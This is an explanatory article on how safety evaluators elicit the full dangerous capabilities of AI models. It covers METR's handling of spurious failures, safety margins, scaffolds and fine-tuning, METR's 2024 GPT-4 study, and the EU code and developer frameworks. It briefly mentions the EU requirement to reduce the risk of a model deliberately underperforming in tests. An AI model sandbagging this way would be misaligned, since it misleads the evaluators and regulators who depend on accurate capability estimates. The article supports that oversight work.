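METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, published a procedure that starts like an ordinary comparison of prompts. The team improves its prompts and tools on one set of tasks, then runs the model on a separate test set with a suitable token budget and number of runs for each task.

When the model fails, evaluators read the failed runs to decide which failures are spurious, METR's term for those that a little more work would have prevented. A software bug or a refusal could cause one. The team can count a spurious failure as a success, patch that run by hand, or fix the underlying problem and run the task again. A real failure comes from a limit that the team tried in good faith to overcome on the first set of tasks, and it still counts as a failure in the test.

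Suppose a model succeeds in 45 of 100 test runs, fails 20 for spurious reasons and fails 35 for real ones. Its raw score is 45%. Counting the spurious failures as successes is quick and gives 65%, but that is probably too high, because some of those runs would have failed later for another reason. If the team fixes the problems, repeats the 20 runs and sees 12 succeed, the score is 57%.

The evaluator then adds a safety margin for what users may achieve later. Suppose the developer has decided that a model needs stronger safeguards at 75%, and expects better prompts and tools to add up to 15 points before the next test. The estimate of 65% becomes 80%, and the estimate of 57% becomes 72%. Only the first reaches the threshold, so whether the developer has to strengthen the safeguards would depend on how the team treats 20 failed runs.

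Repairing failures during a test would invalidate a comparison of two prompts. A safety evaluator can accept such repairs because they push the estimate of a model's capabilities upwards, where errors do less harm. But METR warns in its *Autonomy Evals Guide* that evaluators may overestimate a model if they excuse real failures, and underestimate it if a fixable weakness never shows up as a specific failure.

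The team should also write down a stopping rule before it sees any results. For failures that are neither clearly spurious nor clearly real, METR lets evaluators count the rest as real once they have fixed at least the five most important types on the first set of tasks. A team could also stop once it has spent as much effort as the people it is trying to match, or once several rounds of changes have barely improved the model's performance. Such a plateau is convincing only if the team tried different kinds of changes.

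METR hopes that a small, experienced team can do all this within a month. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days, or about a month, for most risks and methods. If the score is still rising when time runs out, the evaluators haven't found an upper limit and should report that. METR was in this position with OpenAI's o1 models in 2024. Small changes to the software around the models had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

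### Prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning

Prompting alone takes the least effort of any form of elicitation and is the closest to how most people use a model. Varied prompts with generous thinking limits may be enough for a question-and-answer test, but they are not enough for a task such as breaking into a network, which takes many actions, each depending on the result of the last.

Tasks like that need tools and a scaffold, which is a program that lets the model act repeatedly, for example by running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. The EU code requires tests to match the model's expected use, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". An evaluator who tests the model only in a chat window would therefore not meet this requirement if the developer plans to sell it as a coding agent. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* lists research on how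 different scaffolds affect a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

Fine-tuning is a stronger check than prompting because it can bring out abilities that none of the prompts did. If a model fails with every prompt tried but succeeds after a little training on similar tasks, anyone who obtains the weights could train it the same way. The training may have added the ability instead of revealing it, as in the dispute over reasoning models. This distinction matters less for a safety decision, because an attacker would be just as dangerous either way.

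Failure after fine-tuning isn't proof of safety, though. In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, points out that models might do better with strategies no human would use than by imitating human demonstrations. The training may also need more examples than the evaluators have. Redwood concludes that how well elicitation works is a messy empirical question.

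Which version of a model evaluators can access can matter as much as how they prompt it. Under the EU code, evaluation teams should get, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safety mitigations. With that version, they don't have to guess whether a model that refuses a task is able to do it.

### METR's 2024 study of extra effort

METR measured how much modest extra effort adds to an agent's performance, to help developers set safety margins. It used 195 fairly easy tasks in 12 groups, such as repairing a faulty server, copying a simple web game and answering science questions with web access. Each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task, by which point success rates had levelled off. The table gives three of the results for GPT-4, with 95% confidence intervals.

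| Model and scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Base model, simple scaffold and a few-shot demonstration | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 release, simple scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 release, more tools and a second model to choose actions | 38% ± 6 |

In the last row, GPT-4 proposed eight actions at every step, and a model that METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings picked the best. OpenAI's own further training of the base model added about 26 points, as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's most advanced agent. METR's additions raised the score by only 8 more points, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that dramatic gains are hard to get once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, though it expected that there was still substantial room for improvement.

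A gain that isn't statistically significant can still matter to someone setting a safety margin. If we treat the two scores as independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points, and a cautious evaluator would plan for the upper end.

Other features of the study could have made its estimates too high or too low. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so better prompts might have narrowed the first gap. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, and full access to the weights might have produced larger gains. Questions and reasoning problems made up 61% of the score, although METR was mainly interested in agents. Two open-source agents, AutoGPT and one built with LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model, so an evaluator who picks one ready-made scaffold may accidentally lower the score.

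These numbers are out of date. GPT-4 did not write a long chain of thought before acting, so the 8-point gain may not hold for the models of late 2026.

### What the EU code and the developers promise

METR compared 12 developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that seven covered elicitation, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three companies have since published new documents: Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July.

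| Document | Effort in testing | Allowance for later gains | When to assess again |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | At least state of the art | A margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" | When capabilities change materially, and usually every six months for the most capable models |
| Google DeepMind | The scaffolding and compute that people will probably use | Alert thresholds that should give warning before a critical level | When a new version is substantially more capable and could undermine the case for safety |
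| OpenAI | "State-of-the-art evaluations", with each one-time elicitation treated as a lower bound | "Appropriate safety margins" | Before deployment, and possibly at any other stage |
| Anthropic | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk | No set margin | Every three to six months, and when it releases a significantly more capable model |

The EU code has the most demanding written requirements. It defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, and names prompt engineering, fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and extra computation as ways to achieve this. Developers must also reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. In their reports to the EU's AI Office, they must describe how they elicited the model's capabilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Regulators can use the samples to spot failures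 that a better prompt would have fixed.

The code also requires the developer to update its report if further training, new tools or more computation materially change what a model can do after release. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment before customers get the new version.

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the European Commission could not take enforcement action until August 2, 2026. Some developers had already reported relevant practices. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), also from the Future of Life Institute, records flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and the use of five attempts to score tests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

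Google DeepMind accepts in its framework that others may put "significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than we put into assessing risk", so its tests must be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder at that than Google does. It can also use evidence of how much its models are speeding up its own work. The exception is reasonable as long as Google stays near the front of the field.

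OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation "as a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. In August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had cyber capabilities at the critical level, the highest in its Preparedness Framework (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

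Anthropic's policy covers elicitation in the least detail. The first version, from 2023, included a rule to spend 1% of compute on elicitation and a sixfold buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced them with a more general requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries". Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, and that wording now appears only in the list of past changes. The company still promises regular risk reports that include its evaluations, with outside review in some cases. According to its *Voluntary Commitments*, it also has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so the policy doesn't cover everything the company must do.

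### Objections to testing this hard

One objection is that elicitation never has to end, because someone can always try another prompt. A developer that waited for proof that no prompt would work could never release anything. Stopping rules limit the work, but the model may still be capable of more than the tests found. OpenAI's approach is sensible because doubt leads to more safeguards instead of endless testing. However, it depends on the developer admitting its doubts, and a company with a product to sell has reasons not to. As models improve, developers may also be unable to rule out that most new models have reached a capability threshold, and the rule would then do little to separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

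Strong elicitation may also overstate what ordinary users achieve. If the worry is that beginners could make a weapon, an expert's prompt may contain the knowledge that beginners lack, so the model's success would not show how much it helps them. A study that gives beginners access to the model is better evidence. But ordinary users don't have to invent good prompts, because one skilled person can publish a scaffold that thousands of others download. The best result matters most for harms that a single attacker could cause, while the typical result matters most for harms that depend on millions of everyday conversations. An evaluator can report both, and the EU code in effect calls for both by covering misuse as well as expected use.

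Fixed margins have a poor record. In *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The 2026 version has no such intervals. Anthropic also dropped its own numbers, explaining that specific methods can become outdated and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the right buffer. Davidson and colleagues' estimates support this. They typically estimated that a single enhancement was worth as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute, so one good technique could use up a sixfold buffer.

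But flexible margins are harder to check. An outsider with the right data could work out whether a developer had kept a sixfold buffer, but people can argue indefinitely about whether a margin is "appropriate". A developer could publish a numerical margin with a date for revising it, and test again sooner if a new technique raises scores by more than the margin. That would require frequent testing. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it can now improve models more often, sometimes without major new training runs, and has adopted evaluations that it can repeat more often. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI combines these cheaper tests with occasional, more rigorous ones.

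Work on prompting for safety evaluations may also spread better methods. In the forum discussion *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, one participant argues that evaluators either miss important capabilities and create false confidence, or publicly work on making models more capable. Evaluators can reduce the risk of spreading methods by publishing the score and how much effort they put in while keeping the scaffold private. Other researchers then can't repeat the test, but a regulator still could if the developer shared the details in confidence.
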